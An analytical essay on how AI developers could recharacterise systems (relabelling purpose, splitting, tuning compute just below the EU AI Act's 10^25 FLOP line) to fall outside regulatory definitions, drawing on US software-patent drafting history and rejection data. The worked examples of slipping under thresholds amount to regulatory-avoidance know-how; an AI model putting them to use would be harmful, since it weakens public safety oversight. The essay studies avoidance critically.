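# How AI developers can avoid regulatory definitions by recharacterising their systems, with patent drafting as a model

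## What it means to recharacterise a system to avoid a legal definition

Laws on artificial intelligence apply only to systems that fit their definitions, and the company that builds a system usually supplies the description that officials test against the definition. Take a camera and an AI model that together decide when the doors of a lift close. If the manufacturer states that the purpose is to keep the doors from striking passengers, the system has a "safety function" under the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. That makes it a candidate for the Act's "high-risk" category, which carries heavy duties. Suppose the manufacturer writes instead that the system serves solely to shorten waiting times. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, a system intended solely for performance optimisation, convenience or user assistance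 has no safety function, and it is the provider who determines what the system is for. Camera, model and doors are the same in both cases. (The definition also mentions components whose failure endangers people, so the manufacturer's wording does not settle every case.)

A system's characterisation is the description that officials compare with a legal definition, covering the system's kind, purpose, boundaries and measured properties. A developer recharacterises a system by changing that description, or by changing just enough of the system to support a new one, so that the legal result changes but the risk does not. Patent applicants have done something similar with software for five decades, and courts and patent offices have responded, mostly in public documents, but AI law has no such record yet.

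### How a definition triggers duties

Legal duties apply when someone's description of the facts fits a category named in a rule. American fuel-economy rules, for example, set one target for passenger cars and a lower one for light trucks. Chrysler's PT Cruiser had roughly the dimensions of a compact car but counted as a light truck, so its target in 2000 was 20.7 miles per gallon instead of 27.5, according to Northwood University's figures. The blog Written Description (2016) lists the car among innovations aimed at regulatory loopholes.

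Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, separates four parts of a law's scope: what it regulates, whom, where and from when. Recharacterisation mostly concerns the "what", though the "whom" matters too. A definition is over-inclusive if it covers cases that don't need regulation given the law's aim, and under-inclusive if it leaves out cases that do. Schuett adds that a definition should be precise, and that officials should be able to apply it easily using information they typically have. These requirements are sensible, but they lead legislators towards properties that are easy to state or count, such as a weight, a number of operations or a declared purpose, and developers can often change such a property without changing much else.

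People can also see where a precise rule stops applying. The law review article *Good Faith and Law Evasion* describes how sanctions can give people both a reason to change their conduct and guidance on how to change it. Sometimes the legislator wants that change. If a developer removes a dangerous feature to leave a regulated category, the law has worked as a deterrent. It has failed only if the new conduct is as contrary to its aims as the old conduct was.

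### Relabelling, splitting and redesign to the threshold

Relabelling changes a system's name or stated purpose but not the system itself. The lift manufacturer's second description would be relabelling if building owners still relied on the system to protect passengers. *Inventing Around Copyright* (Burk, 2014) gives an older example. Early American copyright law had no category for motion pictures, so film-makers registered their films as collections of still photographs until Congress added movies to the statute in 1912. Like patent applicants, these film-makers wanted to get into a legal category rather than avoid one.

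Splitting redraws a system's boundaries by presenting one system as several, or a part as the whole. The American company Aereo, for example, streamed broadcast television to paying subscribers over the internet. Copyright owners have the exclusive right to perform their programmes publicly, but earlier court decisions had treated a recording as private if the service stored it for one user and played it back only to that user. Aereo therefore installed thousands of tiny antennas, assigned one to each subscriber who asked for a programme, and kept a separate copy in a folder that only that subscriber could open. This let Aereo describe what viewers saw as a television service as a very large number of private recordings. An appeals court accepted this, over a dissent by Judge Chin, who called the design "Rube Goldberg-like" and saw no reason for the tiny antennas except to get around the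 law. The Supreme Court largely agreed with Chin in 2014.

Redesigning a system to the threshold changes the system itself, but only in the respect that the definition measures. Japan's fuel-economy standards became laxer in steps as a car's weight rose. According to EPIC, the University of Chicago's energy policy institute, Koichiro Ito and James Sallee plotted the weights of cars on the Japanese market between 2001 and 2013 and found that the number of cars jumped just past each step. Manufacturers were apparently adding enough weight to some cars to move them into the next class. About 10% of cars on the market carried this extra weight. Heavier cars burn more fuel, so the rule worsened the fuel economy it was meant to improve.

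Real cases combine these moves. Aereo, for example, could not have split its service on paper without also building the antennas. The distinction still matters to anyone who has to respond, because a regulator who disregards labels will defeat only the first of the three.

### Avoidance, evasion and avoision

Tax lawyers have the most settled vocabulary for this conduct. Painter (2024), in *Avoision*, illustrates it with a taxpayer's residence. Moving to another jurisdiction to pay less tax is lawful avoidance, while lying to the tax authority about where one lives is unlawful evasion. Avoision lies somewhere between the two, as when someone structures a transaction to look like a lightly taxed kind when it is economically a heavily taxed kind. The word goes back to *Tax Avoision*, a 1979 collection of essays from the Institute of Economic Affairs, a British free-market think tank.

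Writers disagree about how close to illegality avoision has to be. Painter describes it as conduct that is highly likely, though not certain, to be illegal. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) instead counts conduct as avoision under the EU AI Act if it complies with the letter of the Act, runs against the Act's intent in some way, and makes economic sense for the firm. This second test is more useful for studying definitions, because a reworded description of a system may be literally correct. But the two accounts differ less than they seem to, because much of what people call avoidance sits in a grey area where only a court challenge shows whether it is legal (Tax Justice Network, *Tax avoidance and tax evasion*). For example, Aereo's design appeared to comply with the letter of copyright law until the Supreme Court held that it did not.

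The condition about economic sense is easy to meet. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance with the AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and raise development costs by up to 17%. The Act's fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue. A firm therefore has a reason to avoid compliance costs by moving its system out of the regulated category, rather than by breaking the rules outright and risking a fine.

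The condition about intent is harder to apply because someone has to say what the law is for. The AI Act has two declared aims, protecting people and promoting innovation, and a firm that avoids a burdensome category can usually claim to serve one of them. In some fields, getting around the wording is even welcome. Burk notes that American patent courts praise competitors who "invent around" a patent, meaning that they develop a product just outside its wording, because this yields new technology. On that view, inventing around is not avoision. The 1979 volume went further and defended tax avoision as a fair answer to an overbearing state. Calling something avoision therefore involves a judgement about the law as well as the conduct.

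### Drift and honest scoping

Drift occurs when technology changes but a legal definition does not, so that some systems fall outside the definition without anyone having intended it. Burk distinguishes this from deliberate avoidance in copyright law. Photography and sound recording outgrew the statute by accident, whereas the designers of Aereo first studied the limits of the law and then built a system to fall outside them. In AI, a developer might adopt a cheaper training method to save money and end up with a model below a threshold that the previous model exceeded. The developer has not recharacterised anything, but a legislator may still want to amend the rule, because the legal result has changed and the risk may not have.

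Honest scoping is the ordinary case, in which a system really does fall outside a definition and its developer says so. Schuett illustrates over-inclusiveness with a game-playing program, which fits many definitions of AI but needs no regulation. A developer that words its documents carefully to keep such a program out of a burdensome category does not defeat the law's purpose. EU legislators gave a similar reason for rewriting the definition that governs the lift, saying that the old wording risked classifying systems as high-risk when their dangers did not justify it.

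It can be hard to tell from the outside whether a product was changed to escape a definition or just happens to fall outside it. Yew and colleagues report that when the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers turned to radiation and mutagenic chemicals, which also alter a plant's genes but fell outside the rules. Written Description adds that most scientists would call the resulting crops genetically modified, and might worry about them more than about crops made with precise techniques. Switching to these methods in response to the rules looks like redesign to escape a definition, but breeders had been inducing mutations this way for decades before the rules existed, and a breeder who simply carried on was not avoiding them. Because identical seeds can be made for different reasons, evidence of motive matters, and so does timing. A change that closely follows a new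 rule, as with the Japanese cars, is much better evidence of avoidance than the mere fact that a product falls outside the definition.

### Patent claims

A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from making, using, selling or importing an invention for a limited time. The scope of that right depends on the claims, which are the numbered sentences at the end of the document. The applicant writes them, nearly always through a specialist attorney, and has considerable freedom in how to describe the invention. Someone who has devised a better way to sort parcels by computer might claim a method of sorting, a machine that sorts, or a storage medium holding the program, even though all three may use the same code.

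A patent examiner then compares the claims with the law and with earlier technology, and allows or rejects them. After a rejection, the applicant can argue, or reword the claims and try again. The examiner checks, among other things, whether a claim covers the kind of thing that a patent can protect at all. This subject-matter test is separate from the test for novelty. In the United States, a claim to an abstract idea fails it, however new the idea is. An applicant whose claim fails gets no patent on it, and so has a strong reason to find wording that passes.

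In patent law, a competitor may try to stay outside the wording of a claim that someone else owns. American courts limit this through the "doctrine of equivalents", under which trivial variations on an invention still infringe. A patent applicant, meanwhile, may try to word a claim so that it passes the subject-matter test. An AI developer most closely resembles the applicant, because the applicant writes the description that determines the legal category.

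### The vocabulary of AI rules

Many AI rules depend on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single calculation on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. (The similar-looking FLOP per second measures the speed of hardware.) For the usual kind of language model, a common estimate is

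training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the word fragments that it learns from. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens comes to 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is above the 10²⁵ line at which the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk". With 8 trillion tokens the same model comes to 9.6 × 10²⁴, just below it.

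Compute thresholds are one way of identifying "frontier models". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for the most capable foundation models, which are general-purpose models that take large amounts of data and computing power to produce. Its examples from March 2025 included OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Newer models have long since overtaken these, so the models that count as frontier keep changing, but a statute needs a criterion that stays fixed long enough to apply. The report describes thresholds, whether in FLOP or in numbers of users, as imperfect but often necessary, and advises legislators to plan for replacing the measure itself, not only the number.

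A "high-risk system", by contrast, is defined by its use. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples such as software that sorts job applicants' CVs and credit scoring that can deny someone a loan. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, the rules for high-risk systems will apply to sensitive uses like these from December 2027, and to AI built into regulated products such as lifts from August 2028.

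The Act divides duties by role. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system in the course of its work. If a software firm sells a CV-sorting tool to a supermarket chain, the firm is the provider and bears most of the duties, and the chain is the deployer. The provider also sets the system's "intended purpose" through the documents it writes. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines this purpose as the use specified in the instructions, the sales material and statements, and the technical documentation.

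In many cases the provider also decides whether its system falls within the legal category, which is called self-classification. The provider counts its own FLOP, or reads its own statement of the system's purpose, and concludes that a set of duties does or does not apply. An authority may later disagree if it reviews the classification.

There is little direct evidence of how developers use this freedom. Yew and colleagues, who have published a taxonomy of avoision under the AI Act, found little documentation of it in practice and argued largely from older episodes in other fields. That is unlikely to change soon, because the high-risk rules are still a year or more away. The patent record is the longest available substitute. It shows what applicants rewrote when a subject-matter test tightened, whether they changed the invention or only the wording, and how courts and examiners responded.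 The comparison is imperfect, partly because patent applicants want to fall inside a legal category and must first satisfy an examiner, while AI developers mostly want to fall outside one and often classify their own systems.

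## Software patents in the United States from Benson to Alice

Section 101 of the US Patent Act allows patents on processes, machines, manufactured articles and compositions of matter. Courts have long read an exception into it for laws of nature, natural phenomena and abstract ideas. Software fits this scheme awkwardly because the same program can be claimed as a method, a machine or a storage medium, which fall into different categories. For much of the period between 1972 and 2014, the choice of form could decide whether a claim passed the subject-matter test.

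### One procedure, three claims

Suppose a courier company has to decide which parcels to load first. For each parcel, a program subtracts the expected travel time from the delivery deadline, which gives the latest time at which the parcel can leave, and then lists the parcels in that order. A parcel due at 5 p.m. with six hours to travel must leave by 11 a.m., so it goes ahead of one due at 3 p.m. that needs only two hours. An attorney could claim this in three forms:

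- A method claim: "A method of ordering parcels for dispatch, comprising (a) receiving in a computer a delivery deadline and an expected travel time for each parcel; (b) subtracting the travel time from the deadline to obtain a latest departure time; and (c) listing the parcels in order of latest departure time."
- A system claim: "A dispatch system comprising a data storage unit holding a delivery deadline and an expected travel time for each parcel, and a processor configured to perform steps (b) and (c)."
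- A storage-medium claim: "A computer-readable medium holding instructions that cause a processor to perform steps (a) to (c)."

The three forms give the owner different rights. A rival infringes the method claim by carrying out the steps, the system claim by making, using or selling a computer set up to do so, and the medium claim by making or selling the disk. An attorney therefore has a reason to write all three even if none of them has trouble with the subject-matter test. (The procedure itself would surely fail the separate test for novelty.)

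### Benson and the first drafting answers

In *Gottschalk v. Benson* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court considered two patent claims on a method of converting numbers from binary-coded decimal to ordinary binary. Binary-coded decimal stores each decimal digit separately, so 53 is 0101 0011, while in ordinary binary it is 110101. One claim described the steps without specifying any particular hardware. The other named a "reentrant shift register", a circuit that holds digits and moves them along. The Court rejected both claims, even though the second named a register. The formula had no substantial practical use except in a digital computer, so a patent on using it there would in effect be a patent on the algorithm itself. The Court added that it was not ruling out patents on all programs.

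*Benson* quotes a 1966 presidential commission, which reported that applicants who could not patent programs directly were making "indirect attempts" by describing them as processes or programmed machines, a practice the commission wanted to stop.

The Court of Customs and Patent Appeals, which then heard appeals from the Patent Office, was more accommodating. Justice Stevens recounts its decisions in his dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Diamond v. Diehr* (1981). In 1969 the appeals court had held that a computer with a new program was physically different from the same computer without it, so an applicant could patent a program by claiming an apparatus. After *Benson*, the court continued to allow this by applying that decision only to process claims. It also came to read *Benson* as excluding only process claims that covered every use of a formula. Drafters could therefore avoid *Benson*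 by claiming the computer or by limiting the method to one field. Giles Rich, one of the appeals judges, objected in 1974 that patentability would now depend on the form in which an applicant claimed a program.

### Flook and the "draftsman's art"

Dale Flook's application took the second route. It concerned alarm limits in the catalytic conversion of hydrocarbons, a group of processes used in oil refining. An alarm limit is a number, such as a temperature, above which an alarm may sound, and operators need to move it when conditions change, for instance during start-up. Flook's formula was

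new base = (1 − F) × old base + F × current reading,

where F is a weight between 0 and 1, and the alarm limit is the new base plus a fixed margin. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Parker v. Flook* (1978) works through an example. With an old base of 400 degrees, a margin of 50, a weight of 0.8 and a reading of 425, the new base is 80 + 340 = 420, and the alarm limit rises from 450 to 470. The claim covered the formula only in catalytic conversion, and it ended with a step in which the operator or computer adjusted the limit to the new figure.

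The appeals court allowed the claim because anyone could still use the formula elsewhere. The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three. Stevens, who wrote the opinion, said that a competent draftsman could attach some final step to almost any formula, and that mentioning a use in surveying would not have made Pythagoras's theorem patentable. Flook had also argued that any specific implementation of a principle automatically satisfies section 101, leaving only novelty and obviousness to be tested, which is roughly how European patent law now works. Stevens replied that eligibility would then "depend simply on the draftsman's art".

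To avoid this, the Court treated the formula as already known and looked for "some other inventive concept" in the way Flook applied it. It found none, because refineries already monitored temperatures, adjusted alarm limits and used computers for both. Justice Stewart objected in dissent that this made novelty part of a test that was supposed to come before the novelty test. He also pointed out that thousands of patented processes probably contained some step that would be unpatentable alone. His first objection is fair, because it is hard to look for an inventive concept without asking what is new. But if the Court had ignored what was conventional, Flook's final step would have been enough to make his method eligible for a patent.

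In 1978 the parcel method would almost certainly have failed, because the subtraction would have counted as known, and receiving data and printing a list would have added nothing inventive. The outcome for the system claim is harder to predict. The reasoning in *Flook* counts against it, but Flook had claimed only a method, and the appeals court had been treating machines differently. The medium claim would probably have failed too, because the Patent Office regarded a program on a disk as "printed matter", like words on a page, and still did in 1994.

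### Diehr's rubber press

Three years later, the Supreme Court found a similar invention eligible for a patent. Diehr and Lutton wanted to cure synthetic rubber in a heated press for the right length of time. A well-known equation gives that time from the temperature inside the press, but the press cools by varying amounts while it is open for loading. Manufacturers had therefore relied on a cautious estimate and often over- or undercured the rubber. The applicants claimed a process in which a computer continually receives temperature readings from the mould, recalculates the curing time, and opens the press when the time is up.

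The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the claim was patentable subject matter. Justice Rehnquist's majority opinion required examiners to consider a claim as a whole, without first separating its old elements from its new ones. Read that way, the claim covered a way of moulding rubber. Rehnquist kept the rule that adding a token step after a calculation does not make it patentable, because otherwise a competent draftsman could evade the limits on what can be patented. Justices White and Powell, who had voted against the applicant in Flook, joined the majority.

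Stevens, now in dissent, thought the two inventions were nearly the same. Each took readings, recalculated a number and acted on it, and nothing in Diehr's application suggested anything new about the thermometers. He cited two commentators, Blumenthal and Riter, who had rewritten Diehr's claim in the format of Flook's. Their version began "An improved method of calculating the cure time" and ended with an output signal from the computer. They concluded that even the appeals court, which had sided with Diehr, would probably have rejected it, and Stevens agreed. Patentability thus seemed to depend on whether the drafter presented this control system as a way of making rubber or as a way of calculating a time.

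The exercise is good evidence that drafting mattered, but the rewording also changed what the claim covered. A firm that calculated curing times without moulding any rubber might infringe the rewritten claim but would not infringe Diehr's. Patent applicants who add steps to pass the test usually give up some of their monopoly, because the claim's wording also determines what the patent covers. An AI developer that rewords a system's stated purpose may give up much less.

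### Machines, disks and share prices

In 1982 Congress replaced the appeals court with the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals from the whole country. Its decision in *In re Alappat* (1994) concerned an oscilloscope, an instrument that draws electrical signals on a screen. A sloping line drawn in pixels looks jagged. *Summary of In Re Alappat* explains that Alappat's device smoothed the line by setting each pixel's brightness according to its distance from the line. The claim listed a "means" for each calculation, and Alappat admitted that the claim would also cover an ordinary computer running a suitable program.

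The majority accepted the claim anyway, reasoning that programming "creates a new machine" because a general-purpose computer becomes a special-purpose one when it runs particular software. Judge Rich wrote the opinion. In 1974 he had objected to letting a claim's form decide whether it was patentable, although *Diehr* had changed the law since then. Chief Judge Archer dissented, using the example of a composer who records a new song on a compact disc. The song determines the pattern of tiny pits in the disc, so the disc has a new physical structure, but the composer has invented only music. In Archer's view, the majority looked only at whether a claim described a structure and ignored what the applicant had discovered.

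The next step was to claim the disk containing the program. *Printed Matter and Computer Software*, part of Digital Law Online's treatise, explains why IBM did this. IBM already had a patent on a technique for filling in polygons on a screen, with both method and system claims, but the people who directly infringed those claims were mostly users running the software. A competitor that only sold the program on floppy disks was at most a contributory infringer, which is harder to prove because, among other things, the competitor must have known about the patent. IBM therefore filed another application, in the name of Gary Beauregard and his co-inventors, for a storage medium holding the program. IBM wanted a claim that sellers of the disks would infringe directly, and it had to overcome the subject-matter test to get one.

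The Patent Office rejected the disk as printed matter, and IBM appealed with the support of ten briefs from industry and lawyers' associations. The office then conceded. In *In re Gary M. Beauregard* (1995), the Federal Circuit recorded the Commissioner's new position that programs embodied in a tangible medium, such as a floppy disk, are patentable. Because no dispute remained, the court sent the case back without ruling on the merits. Attorneys still call a claim to a program stored on such a medium a "Beauregard claim".

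The office then had to explain why a disk with a program on it was patentable and a disk with a song was not. Its draft guidelines based the distinction on whether the contents could direct a computer to behave in a particular way. Digital Law Online objected that the disk was the same kind of object in both cases and that only the intended use of the data differed. In its final 1996 guidelines, the office classed programs and data structures as "functional" and distinguished them from music and literary works. Meanwhile, software sales were moving to the internet, where there was no disk to claim. In its training materials, the office suggested claiming a data signal on a carrier wave instead, but the Federal Circuit later held that a signal fits none of the four categories in section 101.

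The most permissive decision was *State Street Bank & Trust Co. v. Signature Financial Group* (1998), about software that calculated the share price of an investment fund. The Federal Circuit held that a machine's transformation of dollar amounts into a final share price was a practical application of mathematics, because it produced "a useful, concrete and tangible result". The law firm Oblon, in *State Street Bank*, thought the decision might allow patents to protect all useful algorithms. Scott Alter, a patent lawyer, told colleagues in *The Effects of State Street* (2000) that "virtually anything is patentable" under the court's test.

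All three parcel claims would have passed this test. A list showing which parcel to load first is useful and concrete, the programmed computer counts as a new machine, and the disk holds functional material. Digital Law Online's *Other Ways of Claiming* remarks that claiming software as a machine seems artificial when the patent really protects a process, but such claims were safe after *Alappat*.

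### Bilski, Mayo and the two-step test

The Federal Circuit later abandoned its *State Street* test in a case about a patent application for a method of hedging. In this method, a commodity dealer makes one series of transactions with consumers and a second with market participants who have the opposite risk, so that price changes balance out. According to the syllabus of *Bilski v. Kappos*, the Federal Circuit held that a process is patentable only if it is tied to a particular machine or transforms an article into a different state or thing, and rejected the application on that basis.

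In *Bilski v. Kappos* (2010), the U.S. Supreme Court also rejected the application, but on other grounds. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Patent-Eligibility of Process Claims Under Section 101 of the Patent Act*, the Court held that the machine-or-transformation standard was not the sole test and relied on its own precedents to find that the claims covered an abstract idea. It reasoned that hedging was a basic economic practice taught in any introductory finance class.

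*Mayo v. Prometheus* (2012) supplied the framework for later software cases, although its patents had nothing to do with software. They covered a way of adjusting the dose of thiopurine drugs, given for autoimmune diseases, by measuring certain substances in the patient's blood. The link between those substances and a harmful or ineffective dose is a law of nature, and doctors already knew how to measure the substances. The Court held that the claims did little more than tell doctors to apply that law, and that an applicant cannot make a law of nature patentable by stating it and adding the words "apply it".

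In *Alice Corporation Pty. Ltd. v. CLS Bank International* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court applied this framework to software. Alice's patents dealt with settlement risk, the danger that only one side of a financial exchange will pay. In the patented scheme, a computer keeps a "shadow" account for each party, permits only transactions that the shadow balances can cover, and at the end of the day sends the banks irrevocable instructions to carry out the permitted transactions. Alice had claimed this as a method, as a computer system and as a medium holding the program. The Federal Circuit had rejected the method and medium claims but split evenly over the system claims. The judges who favoured the system claims pointed to hardware "specifically programmed to solve a complex problem", the argument from *Alappat*.

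The Supreme Court rejected all the claims unanimously, using a test with two steps:

1. The court determines whether the claims "are directed to" a law of nature, a natural phenomenon or an abstract idea. If they are not, the exception does not apply.
2. If they are, the court asks what else the claims contain. It looks at each element separately and then at all of them together, "as an ordered combination". The claim passes if what it adds to the ineligible concept is enough to "transform the nature of the claim", so that it covers a patentable application of the concept.

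The Court described the second step as a search for an "inventive concept", meaning an element or combination of elements that makes the patent "significantly more" in practice than a patent on the ineligible concept itself.

At the first step, Alice's claims were directed to the idea of settling through an intermediary, a practice clearing houses had followed since at least the nineteenth century. At the second step, the claims used the computer only for the conventional functions of keeping records, obtaining data, adjusting balances and issuing instructions. They did not improve the computer itself or any other technology.

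Alice argued that its system claims were different because they named specific hardware, including a "communications controller" and a "data storage unit". Justice Thomas, writing for the Court, replied that nearly every computer has these. He concluded that the system claims were no different in substance from the method claims, and that treating them differently would make eligibility depend on the "draftsman's art", the phrase from *Flook*. He reasoned that if naming a computer were enough, an applicant could claim any principle of the physical or social sciences by describing a computer configured to implement it. Alice had conceded that the medium claims would stand or fall with the method claims, so they needed no separate argument.

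The parcel claims would now very probably fail together. Sending the most urgent goods first is an old way of organising work, and any computer can store, subtract and list. Adding an ordinary conveyor belt to carry the parcels off in order would probably not save the claims, since it resembles the final step in *Flook*. The company would have a better case if it had invented, for example, a sensor that let the sorting line measure something it could not measure before. The Court now explained *Diehr* in this way, saying that its claims had passed because they "improved an existing technological process".

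### An undefined term

The Court never defined an abstract idea. Thomas wrote that there was no need to "delimit the precise contours" of the category, since Alice's scheme closely resembled the hedging in *Bilski*. Alice had proposed limiting the definition to fundamental truths that exist apart from human action. The Court rejected this because hedging is a human practice, yet *Bilski* had treated it as abstract. Justice Stevens had already complained, in a separate opinion in *Bilski*, that the Court gave no satisfying account of the term. In *Yet Again the Supreme Court Narrows Patent Eligibility*, written after *Alice*, the law firm Sunstein described "fundamental flaws" in the Court's reasoning.

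The lack of a definition matters because, as the Court accepted, every invention rests on an abstract idea at some level. An examiner could describe Diehr's process as recalculating a time, which looks abstract, or as curing rubber, which does not. The first step requires the examiner to choose between such descriptions but gives little guidance on how. An applicant whose software resembles neither hedging nor settlement has to argue by analogy.

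The main reply is that drafters would know exactly what to write if the definition were precise. The cases give this a good deal of support. When the appeals court confined *Benson* to processes, applicants could claim machines, and when it confined *Benson* to claims covering every use of a formula, Flook could satisfy the court by limiting his claim to one industry. In *Alappat*, Archer had already doubted that any bright-line rule could separate an idea from its application, and wanted courts to decide case by case.

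Still, this is a better argument for the second step than for leaving the category in the first step undefined. Alice's system claims failed because the Court disregarded generic hardware, and it could have done that with a defined category too. An undefined category also burdens applicants with real inventions, who cannot tell in advance whether their claims will pass. The Court also gave drafters some guidance by noting that Alice's claims did not improve the computer itself or any other technology. An attorney patenting scheduling software after Alice therefore had good reason to describe it as one of those two kinds of improvement.

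## What patent applicants changed after Alice

Researchers have counted millions of the Patent Office's decisions on claims, but it is much harder to find out whether an attorney who got past a rejection changed the invention, the scope of the claim or only the vocabulary. Each written decision, called an "office action", gives the examiner's grounds for allowing or rejecting claims. The Office usually calls a second rejection final, but the applicant can continue by paying another fee.

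### Who learned to avoid rejections

*Eligible Subject Matter at the Patent Office* (Kesan and Wang, 2020) analysed 4.48 million office actions and responses from 2012 to 2016, roughly two years on either side of *Alice*. It covered business methods, software and bioinformatics (computer analysis of biological data such as gene sequences). The control group was manufacturing devices such as machine tools, which almost never receive subject-matter rejections. If rejections rose in business methods but not in manufacturing after June 2014, *Alice* would be a plausible cause.

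They also divided the applications examined after *Alice* by filing date. Attorneys who had filed before the decision did not know the new test when writing, and could later amend the claims but not add new technical material to the description. Attorneys who filed afterwards could write the whole application with the test in mind. Examiners applied *Alice* to both groups, so a difference between the groups may show what drafters had learned.

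The table gives the share of final decisions, meaning allowances and final rejections, that included a subject-matter rejection, as Kesan and Wang report it.

| Field | Decided before *Alice* | Filed before, decided after | Filed and decided after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business methods | 8.5% | 45.4% | 14.1% |
| Bioinformatics | 17.9% | 72.4% | 72.8% |
| Software | 6.5% | 9.7% | 9.8% |

Kesan and Wang conclude that the average business-method applicant learned from *Alice*. In their regressions, *Alice* multiplied the odds of a subject-matter rejection (the chance of a rejection divided by the chance of none) by about 4.6 for business-method applications already on file, relative to manufacturing. They found no such increase for later applications. Among applicants who received a first rejection, *Alice* raised the odds of failing to overcome it about threefold for those who had filed after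 the decision, compared with about fifteenfold for those who had filed earlier.

Kesan and Wang found that applicants in the fields closest to Alice's own patents did not adjust successfully. In finance, the odds of a subject-matter rejection rose about 50-fold for applications filed before the decision and 28-fold for those filed after it. In e-commerce, they rose about 20-fold for both groups. These applicants had read the same opinion and hired the same kind of attorney as applicants in other fields.

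Kesan and Wang also count everything in the Office's Technology Center 3600 as business methods, although that centre examines vehicles, buildings and farm equipment too. Finance and e-commerce account for only about 129,000 of its 575,000 office actions in the data. The average first decision in business methods took about 18 months and the data stop 30 months after *Alice*, so the slower applications filed after the decision are probably missing. If vehicle applications reached examiners sooner than financial ones, they would make up more of the post-*Alice* group, and the group's rejection rate would fall even if nobody had drafted differently. The 14.1% in the table may therefore be due in good part to the mix of inventions.

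In bioinformatics, applicants who could draft with *Alice* in mind did no better at the final stage than those who could not. Kesan and Wang think the decision gave them too little guidance. Another possible reason is that many of these inventions rely on a natural relationship, such as the link between a gene and a disease, which remains a law of nature however an attorney describes it.

Kesan and Wang could not show that *Alice* had any effect on software as a whole. Throughout the period, around 12% of office actions on software applications included a subject-matter rejection, apart from an unexplained dip in 2013, compared with below 1% for mechanical inventions. Rejections may have increased earlier, perhaps after *Bilski* in 2010. In some software fields, applications filed after *Alice* were rejected on this ground more often than those filed before the decision. In computer networks,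 26.5% of office actions on the later applications included a subject-matter rejection, compared with 18% on the earlier ones.

All these estimates assume that, without *Alice*, rejections in the three fields would have followed the same trend as in manufacturing. Kesan and Wang acknowledge that they cannot prove this, because rejection rates were already fluctuating before 2014. The jump in business methods and bioinformatics is large enough that *Alice* very probably caused much of it, but the software results are smaller and so less certain.

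### Machines in the claims after Bilski

An earlier study, *To Bilski, and Beyond* (Maslar and Mehta, 2016), came closer to measuring the wording itself. It examined Patent Office decisions from the four years before and the four years after *Bilski*. Examiners still relied on the machine-or-transformation test after the Supreme Court ruled that it was not the sole test, and they relied on it more heavily for business methods than for other fields such as telecommunications. They also rejected more business methods on subject-matter grounds than before.

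Maslar and Mehta found that applicants were more likely to mention machines or describe transformations in business-method applications than in applications for medical diagnostics. Applicants and their attorneys seem to have noticed which test examiners actually used and drafted for it.

The finding is suggestive, but a comparison between fields is weak evidence of a change in drafting. Most modern business methods run on computers, so their claims would mention machines more often than claims to a blood test even if *Bilski* had not affected drafting. Stronger evidence would come from comparing what successive versions of the same claim covered.

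### Choosing the examiner

Attorneys can also word an application to influence which examiners read it. The Office groups its examiners by field into "art units", which grant patents at very different rates. According to *Avoid the Patent Pit of Despair*, an article on IPWatchdog, a news site for patent lawyers, similar computing inventions can go to a unit that allows 80% of applications or to one that allows 40% or fewer, and some units allow fewer than 10%. As the article described the process in 2020, contractors read each application and classified it by subject, which largely determined its unit. They considered the whole document, but relied most on the claims when deciding whether to classify the invention as a business method.

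The article tested this with an electric-vehicle charging station that the Office had just patented. It drafted several method claims based on the patent and ran each through a LexisNexis tool that predicts which unit will receive a text.

1. A detailed claim described sensors that check whether two parts are aligned before the station converts power from the grid into high-frequency radio waves and sends it to the car. The two likeliest units both had allowance rates of about 82%.
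2. A shorter claim left out the sensors and the alignment. The two likeliest units still allowed more than 80% of applications, but the third likeliest was now a business-method unit with a rate nearly 40 percentage points lower.
3. The author then added a single step to the shorter claim, "billing an account of the user for the power received". The predicted route now led to the business-method units. (The article does not give an allowance rate for this version.)

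The billing step narrows the claim, since a rival who gives the electricity away would no longer infringe, and it probably leads to a tougher examiner. An applicant who leaves the step out avoids both problems, and the company can still bill its customers. This is a mild form of splitting, because the applicant presents the technical part of a commercial service as though it were the whole invention.

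This was one practitioner's test of one invention, and it used a prediction tool rather than actual filings. A reader of the article asked whether anyone had checked the tool's accuracy, and another, who claimed to be an examiner, said that the Office would soon replace the routing system with an algorithm. The algorithm would still use classification codes, which depend on what the application contains. A third reader described researching a unit's record and then copying the exact wording of its official description into the application to "pull that unit". An attorney working on chemical and biotechnology patents said that attorneys in those fields had noticed no comparable differences.

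Kesan and Wang's results give some independent support for steering. Their data include cryptography applications in both the software units and the business-method units. Among applications filed before *Alice*, the Office's new instructions to examiners made failure to overcome a first subject-matter rejection about three times more likely in the software units and 35 times more likely in the business-method unit. Some of that gap reflects differences between the inventions, since a business-method unit receives more applications for payment systems. Appeals offer limited help to an applicant assigned to a business-method unit. Kesan and Wang cite a study of 500 appeals after *Alice*, in which the Office's appeal board fully upheld 80% of the business-method examiners' decisions, against 55% to 66% in three computing and communications centres.

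### What a lower rejection rate can show

A rejection rate can fall for several reasons, only one of which is relabelling. Suppose examiners reject 40 of every 100 applications in some field, and a few years later they reject only 20%. Attorneys may have relabelled half of the failing claims, rewording them without changing what they cover. They may instead have added technical steps, so that the claims pass but protect less. Applicants may have stopped filing 25 of the 40 applications that would have been rejected, which leaves 15 rejections among 75. Or the Office may have told examiners to be more lenient.

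The parcel program shows how similar relabelling and narrowing can look. An attorney could relabel the program by keeping the same three steps and describing the result as "reducing idle time in the depot's control system". The attorney could instead narrow the claim to a sorting line with a newly invented sensor, which would give up coverage of depots without one. Both versions sound more technical than the original, and an office action allowing either would look the same in Kesan and Wang's data.

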